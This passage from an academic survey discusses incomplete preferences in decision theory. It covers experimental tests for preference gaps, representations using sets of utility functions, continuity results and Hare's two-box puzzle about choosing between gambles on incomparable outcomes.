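If she follows the majority of her values, law beats teaching, teaching beats poetry, and poetry beats law. Arrow's theorem implies that no other method will avoid every such problem unless she gives up one of the theorem's conditions, for example by letting a single value always decide.

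Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that a universal scale doesn't exist. They argue that its absence would explain otherwise puzzling findings, including people's inconsistent choices in experiments. This is a claim about how people actually choose, so someone could accept it and still hold that a rational person ought to construct a common scale. Their job example also seems to me to prove too much. If the first candidate's teaching rating were 6.9 instead of 4, few committees that care about both research and teaching would hesitate to appoint the candidate with the far stronger research record. Those committees must have some sense of how the two values trade off, even if they couldn't give an exact rate of exchange.

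## What experiments show about gaps in people's preferences

Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices. Danan (2005) notes in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if the preferences are complete. Suppose a shopper has to take one of two headsets and takes the wireless one. Her choice looks the same whether she preferred it, was exactly indifferent and picked at random, or couldn't rank the headsets and picked one because she had to.

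Part of the difficulty is that "preference" can mean either a pattern in someone's choices (a revealed preference) or the judgement behind them (a psychological preference). The economist Michael Mandler and others have modelled the two separately. In their models, choices are complete but can form cycles, while psychological preferences are transitive but can have gaps. The difference matters when economists use choices to judge how well off people are. *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) shows that when preferences have gaps, each person's well-being is known only within an interval, so any complete ranking of people needs a further value judgement.

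Experimenters have tried several tests to tell gaps from indifference.

| Test | A person who is exactly indifferent | A person with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Add a small bonus to one option | Takes the option with the bonus | May still have no preference |
| Offer to postpone the choice for a fee | Refuses to pay | May pay |
| Allow "I don't know" as an answer | Reports that the options are equal | May say "I don't know" |
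| Offer a coin flip while improving one option step by step | Accepts the flip at one step at most | May accept it at several steps |

The last column uses "may" because a gap doesn't determine what a person will do. Someone who can't rank two options might still pick one, and then the test won't detect the gap. In each test, something other than a gap can also produce the same result.

### Paying to postpone

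Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested whether people would give up a small bonus to postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure sum of money. Participants could commit to the gamble with slightly higher prizes, commit to a slightly higher sum, or keep the two original options open and choose a week later. Someone who preferred one option should have committed to the improved version of it, and someone who was indifferent should have committed to either improved option. Postponing therefore suggests a gap in preferences, by the same reasoning as the small-improvement argument. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete", but even after allowing for this, they still found that people avoid risk, as is usual.

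A person with complete preferences today might still keep both options open for a week because she expects to learn something or feel differently by then. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) raise this objection to postponement experiments in general in *Difficult Decisions*.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) shortened the wait after postponing a choice, so that it lasted only until the end of a laboratory session. Their participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each participant, who then made a final choice from it, and one participant in four won the headset. Winners who had postponed choosing from that menu lost £1 in the first experiment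 and £0.50 in the second.

Of the 154 people who were free to postpone, 35% did so at least once, and this group postponed at nearly half of the menus. In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have postponed to learn more about them. In the second experiment they couldn't, yet postponing was about as common.

It is harder to rule out that participants postponed to avoid the effort of thinking. Only one menu would count, so a participant could avoid thinking about the other 25 by postponing on every menu, at a small expected cost. If so, they should have postponed more often when menus were larger, but they didn't. Another 58 people in the first experiment postponed even when the menu contained a single headset, so difficulty comparing headsets can't explain their choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis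 and report that including them doesn't weaken the main results.

The study also tested whether forcing people to choose makes them less consistent. Among those free to postpone, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those forced to choose. This comparison makes the first group look more consistent than it was, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, the difference fell from 14 percentage points to about 4.

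### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't, and another paid $11 and $9. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know. An algorithm used their rankings to predict which gamble they would prefer in a question they never saw, and some participants received the gamble it predicted. The algorithm ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to withhold rankings they didn't trust.

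About 39% of participants said "I don't know" at least once, but the answer made up only about 3% of all responses. Those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 on average. Nielsen and Rigotti found similar results when they repeated the experiment with new participants and when they changed the algorithm.

People seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two exactly the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They reported ties mostly between similar gambles and gaps between gambles whose payoffs were further apart. In a separate test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs or disguised them as complicated arithmetic, and 76% said "I don't know" at least once.

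Each participant also compared the same gambles without the option of declining. In 14% of the cases where people had stated a preference, they now picked the other gamble. Counting these reversals as gaps that people were unaware of raises the share of people with gaps to 98%, but this is weak evidence of gaps. As Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note, many experiments have found that people choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and random error is one explanation. Someone with complete preferences and a 5% chance of accidentally reversing each of 45 answers would show at least one reversal about 90% of the time.

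The reversals cluster in the comparisons that other participants said they couldn't make, with a correlation of about 0.8. This fits the idea that some pairs are hard to rank, but people may also make more mistakes when two gambles are nearly equal in value. Halevy and colleagues also worry that the algorithm couldn't learn that someone preferred a coin flip between the two gambles to either one. Such a person might say "I don't know" because no better answer was available.

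### Asking for a coin flip

People often choose to flip a coin between two options, even though under expected utility theory the flip can't be better than both, because its expected utility is the average of theirs. In an experiment by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, participants compared a gamble with a series of increasing sums of money. For each sum, they could set the probability of receiving the money instead of the gamble. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, between 50% and 75% of people mixed the two in a way consistent with a gap in their preferences. An indifferent person would mix at one sum at most, since the next sum up would be strictly better than the gamble.

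A taste for randomising would produce the same pattern. It violates independence but is compatible with complete preferences, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether people have this taste or a gap in their preferences. In their earlier work, people were often willing to pay a little to have a choice made randomly, which a gap alone doesn't explain.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) used willingness to pay to separate gaps in preferences from a taste for randomising. Their participants chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds and the same prizes, or let chance decide. About half let chance decide more than once. In a follow-up experiment, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues report, half of the participants who repeatedly let chance decide were never willing to pay a small amount to do so, and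 about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the refusals to gaps and the payments to a taste for randomising. An indifferent person would also refuse to pay, but she shouldn't keep letting chance decide as the known odds improve, unless her indifference is intransitive. Cettolin and Riedl report that neither intransitive indifference nor mistakes can account for the pattern.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, compares a taste for mixing with two rival explanations, which are noise and people's uncertainty about their own preferences. A taste for mixing fits fewer than 15% of the observations.

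Halevy and colleagues ran the most careful test so far. They showed 218 people pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, or mix the two bets. Participants also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize at known odds. They could name a single break-even probability or a range. If the lottery's odds fell within the range, they would receive the bet or the lottery with equal chances.

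Suppose someone gives the range 45% to 55% for both bets. If her preferences are complete, then at 55% she finds an even mix of the lottery and the left-hand bet at least as good as the lottery alone. The same goes for the right-hand bet. If she also likes mixing, an even mix of these two mixes should be at least as good as the lottery. But exactly one of the two bets wins, so the combined mix wins with probability

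½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.525,

which is worse than 0.55. A taste for mixing therefore can't explain her answers. A gap can, because someone who mixes when she can't rank two options hasn't judged the mix to be at least as good as either.

People chose to mix the two bets in 63% of rounds. Exact indifference could explain 32% of these choices, and complete preferences with a taste for mixing could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% fit neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues treat that share as a lower bound on gaps in preferences.

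The researchers also tested two other explanations. If people mixed to avoid the burden of making a definite choice, that burden should have been the same in every round, yet the same people gave exact answers in some rounds and wide ranges in others. If people were trying to minimise their greatest possible regret, their ranges should have been fairly narrow and met some further conditions, but 73% of the ranges broke these conditions.

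One comparison shows how a gap differs from a tie. Participants did about equally well at picking the larger of two squares (58% correct) and the larger of two rectangles (55%). They put both bets at exactly 50% in half of their answers about squares, but in only 18% of those about rectangles. They gave a range for at least one bet in 32% of cases with squares and 54% with rectangles. Rectangles differ in both height and width, so the result fits the idea that gaps arise when people have to weigh one attribute against another.

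### Unsettled tastes and unsettled beliefs

Not all of these gaps count against exact utilities. Someone may be unable to rank two bets because she has no exact probability for the event, even if she has an exact utility for every outcome. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measuring gaps in beliefs separately from gaps in tastes. They would measure a gap in beliefs by the range of known odds that a person can't rank against a bet on an uncertain event, and a gap in tastes by the range of sure sums that she can't rank against a gamble with known odds.

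The shapes experiment measured only gaps in beliefs, because every bet paid the same prize or nothing, and everyone prefers the prize. The word-of-the-day experiment allowed for gaps in both beliefs and tastes, and the gaps it found seem to come mainly from tastes. Among people who were certain of their probability for a verb, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who weren't certain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% reported a gap, almost the same share as before.

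Even these gaps in tastes don't show that any outcomes are incomparable. The outcomes were sums of money, which people rank without trouble. Participants seem not to have settled how much better $14 is than $9, compared with how much better $11 is than $2. Aumann's cocoa drinker likewise could rank the drinks but had no exact break-even point. The headset study comes closer to incomparable outcomes, but headsets matter much less than the cases that philosophers discuss. Karni and Vierø give the example of choosing between a treatment that adds 20 years of life at 70% quality and one that adds 15 years at 90%, but an experimenter can't offer that choice as a prize.

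### How common gaps are, and whether that makes them rational

Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences vary widely with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti's survey of earlier work includes a study from the 1980s in which about 10% of people were undecided and one from 2015 in which 87% were sometimes unsure. The 2015 study paid people based only on their best estimates, so they had no incentive to report their range of doubt accurately. The estimates of 35% and 39% from the headset and word-of-the-day experiments seem more trustworthy, since both attached consequences to declining, but these figures include everyone who showed a gap at least once. A gap is rare for any particular pair of simple gambles, and Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in such cases.

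Exact ties are also common, so researchers can't treat every missing preference as a gap. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from menus of gift cards. Of these people, 100 came close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie. But participants couldn't decline to choose, so some of the ties may have been gaps. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) proposes a design that separates preference, indifference and indecision.

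*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds failures of both completeness and transitivity in the same experimental data. This is a problem for the bonus test, which assumes transitivity when it infers a gap from an ignored bonus. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) show how researchers could use aggregate choices alone to reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences, and they apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

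The frequency of gaps can't show that they are rational. In the headset study, 43% of the people who had to choose every time contradicted themselves at least once, but that doesn't make contradicting oneself rational. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call people who postpone but otherwise choose consistently "not-yet-rational", because they could still fill their gaps later. Testing whether gaps remain after careful thought would be more informative. People in the headset study postponed about as often late in the session as early on, so a little practice didn't remove their gaps, but they had no more than a session to think. Finding that gaps between money gambles are very rare wouldn't help defenders of completeness either, because the argument for rational gaps relies on choices between careers or between parents' lives.

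## Using a set of utility functions instead of one

Aumann's cocoa drinker likes tea best and coffee least, and will say only that the utility of cocoa is between 0.25 and 0.75. We can model this person in two ways. One is to pick a single number from the range that doesn't contradict any of the person's preferences, as Aumann did in 1962. The other is to keep every number in the range and say that the person prefers one gamble to another only when its expected utility is higher for all of them. This second approach, which uses a set of utility functions, has since become the main formal alternative to a single utility.

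### A single utility that respects every preference

Aumann looked for a utility function that meets two conditions. If the agent prefers gamble p to gamble q, then p has the higher expected utility. If the agent is indifferent between them, their expected utilities are equal. If the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent, either gamble may have the higher expected utility.

Aumann showed that, with finitely many outcomes, such a function exists if the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a weak continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if the agent prefers a mixture of x and y to z however small the share of x, then she doesn't prefer z to y. An agent who maximises such a function never chooses an option when she prefers another available one.

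However, the function implies attitudes the agent doesn't have. If we give cocoa a utility of 0.5, the drinker should be indifferent between cocoa and an even chance of tea or coffee. If we give it 0.3, the drinker should prefer the even chance. Both numbers are consistent with all the drinker's preferences, but we can't tell from either where those preferences have gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, consider this a major disadvantage, because nobody could reconstruct the agent's preferences from the function.

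In 1964 Aumann published a correction reporting that Theorem B, one of the original results, was "false as it stands". The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if either of two stronger continuity assumptions replaces the weak one. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Dubra and colleagues also assume a stronger form of continuity, which they use to prove that a utility of Aumann's kind exists even for many infinite sets of outcomes.

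### Preference as agreement within a set

The main theorem of Dubra and colleagues concerns an agent whose relation "at least as preferred as" is transitive but may leave some pairs of gambles unranked. The relation also satisfies independence and the following continuity axiom. If one series of gambles approaches p, another approaches q, and each gamble in the first series is at least as preferred as its partner in the second, then p is at least as preferred as q.

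According to the theorem, preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p is at least as preferred as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of p, calculated with the function u. The agent prefers p to q if every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q and some function gives it a higher one. She is indifferent if every function gives p and q the same expected utility. She has a gap if some functions put p higher and others put q higher. Because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, the set captures the gaps as well as the preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility" in their book, but called it more complicated and less satisfactory, and never published the details.

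The theorem works for a geometric reason. Independence implies that only the difference between two gambles matters. If moving ten percentage points of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff improves one gamble, it improves every gamble that gives Amsterdam at least a ten percent chance. A larger shift of the same kind is also an improvement, and so is combining it with another improvement. The improving changes therefore form a cone, a region that spreads out from the point of no change, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its edges. Any such cone can be described by a collection of linear inequalities, each of which corresponds to a utility function. Nau notes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that when preferences are complete, the cone fills half of the space and a single inequality describes it.

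More than one set can represent the same preferences. We can add a constant to any function in the set or multiply it by a positive number. We can also include the sum of two functions in the set, or a function that others in the set approach as a limit. None of these changes affects which pairs of gambles all the functions rank the same way. Adding every function we can obtain in these ways gives the largest set that represents the preferences, and two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they lead to the same largest set. For a set with only one function u, this is the familiar result that all equivalent utilities have the form a·u + b, with a positive.

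We learn nothing about the agent by counting how many functions favour law, because we could add more functions that favour the alternative without changing her preferences. Averages across the set are also arbitrary, because we could multiply one function by ten and leave the others alone.

Dubra and colleagues left open how far the theorem extends to infinite sets of outcomes that lack the structure they assumed. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, shows that for gambles that each have finitely many possible results, the theorem holds if the full set of outcomes can be listed one after another, but can fail if there are too many to list. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar limit and gave a further axiom that restores the result. These limits concern infinite sets of outcomes, so they don't affect a choice among a few careers.

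### Scoring the lawyer and the poet

Suppose we score the would-be lawyer's two possible careers on pay and fulfilment, so that law gets (8, 3) and poetry gets (3, 8). Her set contains two utility functions. One weights pay at 0.6 and fulfilment at 0.4, and the other reverses the weights. The pay-heavy function gives law a utility of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0. The table shows the other utilities.

| Career | Pay-heavy function | Fulfilment-heavy function |
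|---|---|---|
| Law (8, 3) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Poetry (3, 8) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Law after a raise (8.5, 3) | 6.3 | 5.2 |

The functions rank law and poetry differently, so she has a gap between them. They all rank law with the raise above law without it, so she prefers law with the raise. But the fulfilment-heavy function still ranks poetry above law with the raise, by 6.0 to 5.2, so the gap remains. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true of her, which would be impossible if each career had a single number.

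The example also shows how high law's pay score must be for her to prefer law. The fulfilment-heavy function gives law 0.4 times its pay score plus 1.8, which reaches 6.0 at a pay score of 10.5, and from there on she prefers law. If the pay score falls to 6⅓ or below, she prefers poetry. Closer weights would narrow the range between these two scores. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, for example, she would prefer law from a pay score of about 9.1.

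Adding every intermediate weighting, such as 0.5 for each, would change nothing, because the intermediate functions give every ranking that both original functions give. Any intermediate weighting alone is a utility of Aumann's kind. Equal weights give both careers 5.5, as if she were indifferent, and then give law 5.75 after the raise, as if the raise were enough to make her prefer law. A weight of 0.55 on pay ranks law higher even before the raise, by 5.75 to 5.25.

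### Choosing when the functions disagree

The simplest rule is to discard any option if the agent prefers another available option to it, and to pick any of those left. Suppose our would-be lawyer could also work in a museum (4, 4) or as an editor (5.2, 5.2). Both functions give the museum job 4.0, which is less than either gives law, so she discards it. Both give editing 5.2. She doesn't prefer law to editing, because the fulfilment-heavy function gives law only 5.0, and she doesn't prefer poetry to editing for a similar reason. She can pick law, poetry or editing.

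A stricter rule would exclude editing as well. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, studies this rule, under which an option is admissible only if at least one utility function in the set gives it the highest expected utility. Philosophers call a version of this rule prospectism. Editing fails the test even if the set includes every intermediate weighting, because law gets at least 5.5 when pay has a weight of at least 0.5, and poetry gets more than 5.5 when pay has a smaller weight. The simple rule would exclude editing too if she could flip a coin between law and poetry, since both functions give the coin flip 5.5. She would then prefer the flip to editing without preferring either law or poetry to editing, a consequence that some philosophers reject.

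Either rule leaves her with both law and poetry. She could pick arbitrarily, but the economist Truman Bewley proposed something more definite in 1986. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), adds the assumption that a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it, which he calls inertia. If she already practises law, she turns down the life of a poet, and if she already writes poetry, she turns down the law firm, even after the raise. Two people with the same preferences can therefore end up in different careers, and neither would want to swap.

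Bewley developed the rule to explain economic behaviour, but also argued that inertia is consistent with rationality, though it doesn't follow from it. Someone who moves only to options she prefers can't end up back where she started, so the rule also offers some protection against losing money through a series of trades.

The status quo is harder to identify. A person who plans her whole life in advance has no obvious starting point, so Bewley mainly applies the rule to opportunities that come as a surprise. In one of Bewley's examples, someone will earn either 3 or 5 units next period, thinks the chance of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3, and borrows 2 units now. An insurer then unexpectedly offers her 2 units if her income is low in exchange for 1 unit if it is high. She declines because buying cover wouldn't be better according to every probability in her range. But if she had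 foreseen even a small chance of the offer, borrowing slightly more and planning to buy cover if it became available would have been better according to every probability in that range. For opportunities a person could have expected, Bewley therefore defends inertia only as sensible behaviour for people who can't plan for everything.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that uses a set and still ranks every pair of options. Their agent has a set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of those probabilities. If we apply the same idea to our two utility functions, law and poetry tie at 5.0, and the raise puts law ahead at 5.2. So this rule restores completeness but loses the pattern that the set was meant to capture.

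### Gaps that come from unsettled probabilities

So far the agent has known the probabilities, but unsettled beliefs can also cause gaps, as in the experiment with shapes. Suppose a job at a new firm is worth 10 to her if the firm survives and 0 if it fails, while a secure job is worth 5. She thinks the chance of survival is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected utility of the risky job is anywhere from 4 to 6, so she can't rank the two jobs. She still can't rank them if the secure job improves to 5.2. We therefore can't tell from the small-improvement pattern whether her tastes or her beliefs are unsettled.

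Bewley's theory uses one utility function and a set of probabilities. Suppose a person's utility is proportional to money, and she puts the chance that the firm survives between 40% and 60%. She would pay anything under $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the firm survives, and would sell one only for more than $60. Bewley uses this to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If one person puts the chance of an event between 40% and 60% and another puts it between 50% and 70%, no bet on it is acceptable to both. They will bet only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

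When beliefs and tastes are both unsettled, we could keep a set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities and combine them freely. Nau points out that this approach lacks a natural basis in axioms. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, instead use a set of pairs, each consisting of one probability function and one utility function. Suppose a company has two directors and prefers one option to another only when both directors do. One director gives an event a probability of 0.1 and some middling outcome a utility of 0.1. The other gives the event 0.3 and the outcome 0.4. Free combination would also pair the probability 0.1 with the utility 0.4, and the probability 0.3 with the utility 0.1, although neither director holds either combination.

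Pairs are mathematically less convenient than utility functions alone. The average of two utility functions is another utility function, but averaging our two directors' expected utilities gives results that no single probability and utility function could produce. In the average, the event has a probability of 0.2, and the middling outcome has a utility of 0.325 if the event happens but only about 0.23 if it doesn't.

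An example by Seidenfeld and colleagues, which Nau explains with these same numbers, adds two preferences to the company's. The company now prefers a 0.4 chance of the best outcome to the middling outcome, and the middling outcome to a 0.1 chance of the best. Each director is exactly indifferent about one of these comparisons, so neither director's pair fits the company's preferences any longer, and no other pair does either. Yet these preferences satisfy all of the axioms. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore prove a more qualified theorem, in which the utility of an outcome may vary slightly with events. Nau uses a stronger continuity assumption and a further axiom to obtain a set of pairs in which utility does not vary with events, together with the averages between those pairs.

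### Exact functions and sharp edges

Each function in a set of utility functions still gives every outcome an exact utility. Someone who doubts that the cocoa drinker has one exact utility for cocoa might well ask how using infinitely many exact utilities would help.

The best reply is that each function is one way the agent could fill her gaps without breaking the other axioms, and isn't meant to be an attitude she holds. Nau's approach starts with a finite list of preferences that the agent has stated. Each preference rules out some functions, and the set contains those that remain. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) goes further and treats the whole cone of functions as the agent's utility, and any single function as only a "shadow" of it. On this view, 0.25 and 0.75 are just the odds that Aumann happened to mention, and asking the agent more questions might narrow the range.

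The theorem also assumes that for every pair of gambles, the agent either has a preference, is indifferent or has a gap, which gives the set of utility functions a sharp edge. With a pay score of 10.49, our would-be lawyer has a gap between law and poetry, and with 10.5 she prefers law. A person who can't name one break-even salary is unlikely to have two exact salaries that mark the ends of her indecision. We could model a vague edge with a set of sets, but that larger set would have sharp edges too. Broome's range of acceptable break-even salaries faces the same difficulty. The objection is serious if the set is meant to describe a mind exactly, but it matters less if the set is a model whose edges we can move a little to see whether the advice changes.

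We also need to justify the range of weights. If we allowed every weight from 0 to 1, she would prefer one career to another only if it was at least as good on both pay and fulfilment and better on one. No salary would then be high enough to make her prefer law to poetry. Limits such as 0.4 and 0.6 avoid this result, but choosing them requires a judgement about how pay trades off against fulfilment, and those who believe that no common scale exists will ask what that judgement is based on.

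The philosopher Kangyu Wang raises a related problem for AI agents that pursue several objectives. Such agents usually maximise a weighted sum of the objectives or find the Pareto-optimal options, which can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that neither method can identify incomparable options. A weighted sum is a single utility function, so it assumes completeness. Two Pareto-optimal options may be incomparable, but they may also be equally good, or one may be far better, as in Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A set of utility functions that excludes some weightings can in principle separate these cases, because its functions rank incomparable options differently, give equally good options the same utility, and all rank a clearly better option higher. Such a set doesn't help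 with what Wang calls the Resolution Problem, which is how an agent could settle a hard choice by deliberation instead of picking arbitrarily.

### How continuity can bring completeness back

Two continuity axioms can together rule out gaps, even though they look like technical details. Suppose we lower the pay of a law career that our would-be lawyer prefers to poetry, until we reach the edge of the range where she has a gap. Here the two axioms amount to the following.

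- Closed condition: if every law career that pays more than the edge is at least as preferred as poetry, so is the law career exactly at the edge.
- Open condition: if she prefers a law career to poetry, she still prefers it after a sufficiently small pay cut.

The closed condition implies that she likes the law career at the edge at least as much as poetry. She can't strictly prefer it, because the open condition implies that she would then prefer slightly worse-paid law careers too, and it wouldn't be at the edge. So she is exactly indifferent between the two. Any law career that pays less is worse than the one at the edge, so by transitivity it is also worse than poetry, which leaves no gap.

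Schmeidler (1971) proved the general result in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*. It covers any unbroken range of options, provided the agent has at least one strict preference. Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved a version for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Given transitivity, independence and at least one strict preference, any two of the closed condition, the open condition and completeness imply the third. Karni and Safra (2015) showed that axioms weaker than independence are enough.

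Our example with two functions satisfies the closed condition and violates the open one. When law's pay score is 10.5, the functions give law 7.5 and 6.0 and poetry 5.0 and 6.0, so she prefers law. With even the slightest pay cut, the fulfilment-heavy function scores law below 6.0 and the gap returns. We could instead say that she prefers one option to another only if every function scores it strictly higher. The open condition then holds and the closed one fails, because she prefers law at every pay score above 10.5 but has a gap at 10.5. According to *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (2018), this is presumably why models with incomplete preferences assume only one of the two kinds of continuity.

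McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, consider that more than a small sacrifice, even though the two versions differ only at the edge. They extend the result to infinitely many outcomes and call it an impossibility result. Both conditions express the idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another, and McCarthy and Mikkola find them about equally plausible. A weaker open condition, which covers only small chances of something worse, allows gaps only between options so unrelated that no third option is better than both or worse than both. Our would-be lawyer can imagine a career better than both law and poetry, so the weaker condition doesn't help her.

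McCarthy and Mikkola mention treating the result as a new argument for completeness or as an argument against independence. The result seems weak as an argument for completeness. The two conditions are attractive together for an agent with exact break-even points, because her preferences change by passing through indifference. An agent with a gap instead passes from preference to no preference, and it is hard to see why exact indifference should have to appear at the edge of the gap.

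Continuity can also be dropped entirely, but then even a set of real-valued functions may not be enough. The agent who puts any increase in the chance of survival ahead of a dollar prefers a survival chance of 0.5 + ε without the dollar to a chance of 0.5 with it, however small ε is. Every function in the set must therefore give the gamble without the dollar at least as high an expected utility for each ε above 0. Because expected utility changes smoothly with ε, the same must hold when ε is 0. The two gambles then differ only in the dollar, which she prefers to have, so the set cannot represent her preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas have also studied preferences that lack both axioms, for example in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019). In that setting, representing an agent with gaps in her preferences may require many ordered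 lists of numbers, or similar objects, instead of many real numbers.

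## Choosing between gambles on incomparable outcomes

Suppose an agent's preferences come from a set of utility functions. All the functions can rank one gamble above another even though she is certain not to prefer what the first will give her to what the second would have given her. Philosophers disagree about whether she must then choose the first gamble. The dispute began with a case from Caspar Hare.

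### The two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, imagines someone who has no preference between prize A and prize B, even if either prize comes with a small extra. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, makes A a skiing holiday in the Alps and B a beach holiday. A host tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes in the left box and which goes in the right, and hides the result from the agent. The agent then sees the host add a dollar to the right box, and may take one box home.

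| | A is in the right box (1/2) | B is in the right box (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A + $1 | B + $1 |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Whichever way the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. She may obviously take the right box, but the question is whether she must.

Hare developed two theories that give different answers. Prospectism permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of filling the gaps in her preferences. Every way of filling them gives a utility function u that ranks A + $1 above A and B + $1 above B. The right box therefore beats the left by

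½[u(A + $1) − u(A)] + ½[u(B + $1) − u(B)],

which is positive however u ranks A against B. So prospectism requires her to take the right box. The simpler rule from the last section, under which she prefers whatever all the functions rank higher, has the same result.

Deferentialism lets her have the attitude now that she would have with full information. She would have no preference between the boxes if she could look inside them, so she may take either one. Doody describes a formal version in which the agent may use different utility functions for different states, within certain limits. Suppose one function gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0, another gives A 0 and B 10, and both count a dollar as 1. Under each function, the right box has an expected utility of 6 and the left box 5. But if she uses whichever function gives the left box's prize 10 in each state, the left box has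 a utility of 10 in both states and the right box has 1.

Hare calls the problem a "fork in the road" for decision theorists, and leans towards prospectism. Much of his interest in it is moral. A review of his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a rescuer who can row left and save one person in three hours, or row right and save someone else in two and a half. The rescuer doesn't know who is where. Prospectism requires rowing right, just as it would if the rescuer could save the same person by rowing either way and the other person were beyond help. The reviewer objects that these two situations don't seem morally equivalent, because two people's interests conflict only in the first.

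### Arguments for permitting either box

Bales and colleagues extend ordinary dominance reasoning to argue that the agent may take either box. Suppose one option gives A+ in both states, and another gives A in one state and B in the other. Ordinary dominance doesn't apply, because A+ and B are incomparable, yet it seems clear that the agent should take the first option. Bales and colleagues explain this with Strong Competitiveness, which requires her to choose an option that is never worse than its alternatives if some options pass that test and others fail it. Their official principle, Competitiveness, is more modest and says that an action is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition, so she may take either.

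Hare argued that the dollar gives the agent a reason to take the right box, and that she has no reason to take the left one. Any point in the left box's favor, such as that it might contain the skiing holiday, also applies to the right. Bales and colleagues answer that a dollar is a reason only when other things are equal, and she knows they aren't, because taking the right box means giving up a different holiday. They add a case in which counting reasons one by one leads to a mistake. Someone has lost all her clothes in a fire, and a charity offers her a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. The right box also contains a dollar, and if the coin lands heads, the charity adds a suit to each box.

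| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit shop voucher, suit and $1 | Casual shop voucher and $1 |
| Left box | Casual shop voucher and suit | Suit shop voucher |

She can't rank the two vouchers, but she would vastly prefer a casual voucher and a suit to anything that includes a suit shop voucher. Each box gives her the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, but only the right box has the dollar. Hare's way of counting reasons therefore favours the right box, although she should plainly take the left. This is a good objection to the argument, but it does little to weaken prospectism, because if her preference for the combination is strong enough, every utility function in her set also favours the left box. The holiday case is also different, since a dollar is presumably worth about the same to her with either holiday, whereas a suit is worth more to her with one voucher than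 with the other.

Hare's other argument for the right box compares the puzzle with a simpler game. A coin toss determines whether a single box contains A or B, and the agent may take the box with or without a dollar. She clearly must take the dollar. Her chances of getting each outcome are the same as in the game with two boxes, so if what she may do depends only on those chances, she must take the right box there as well.

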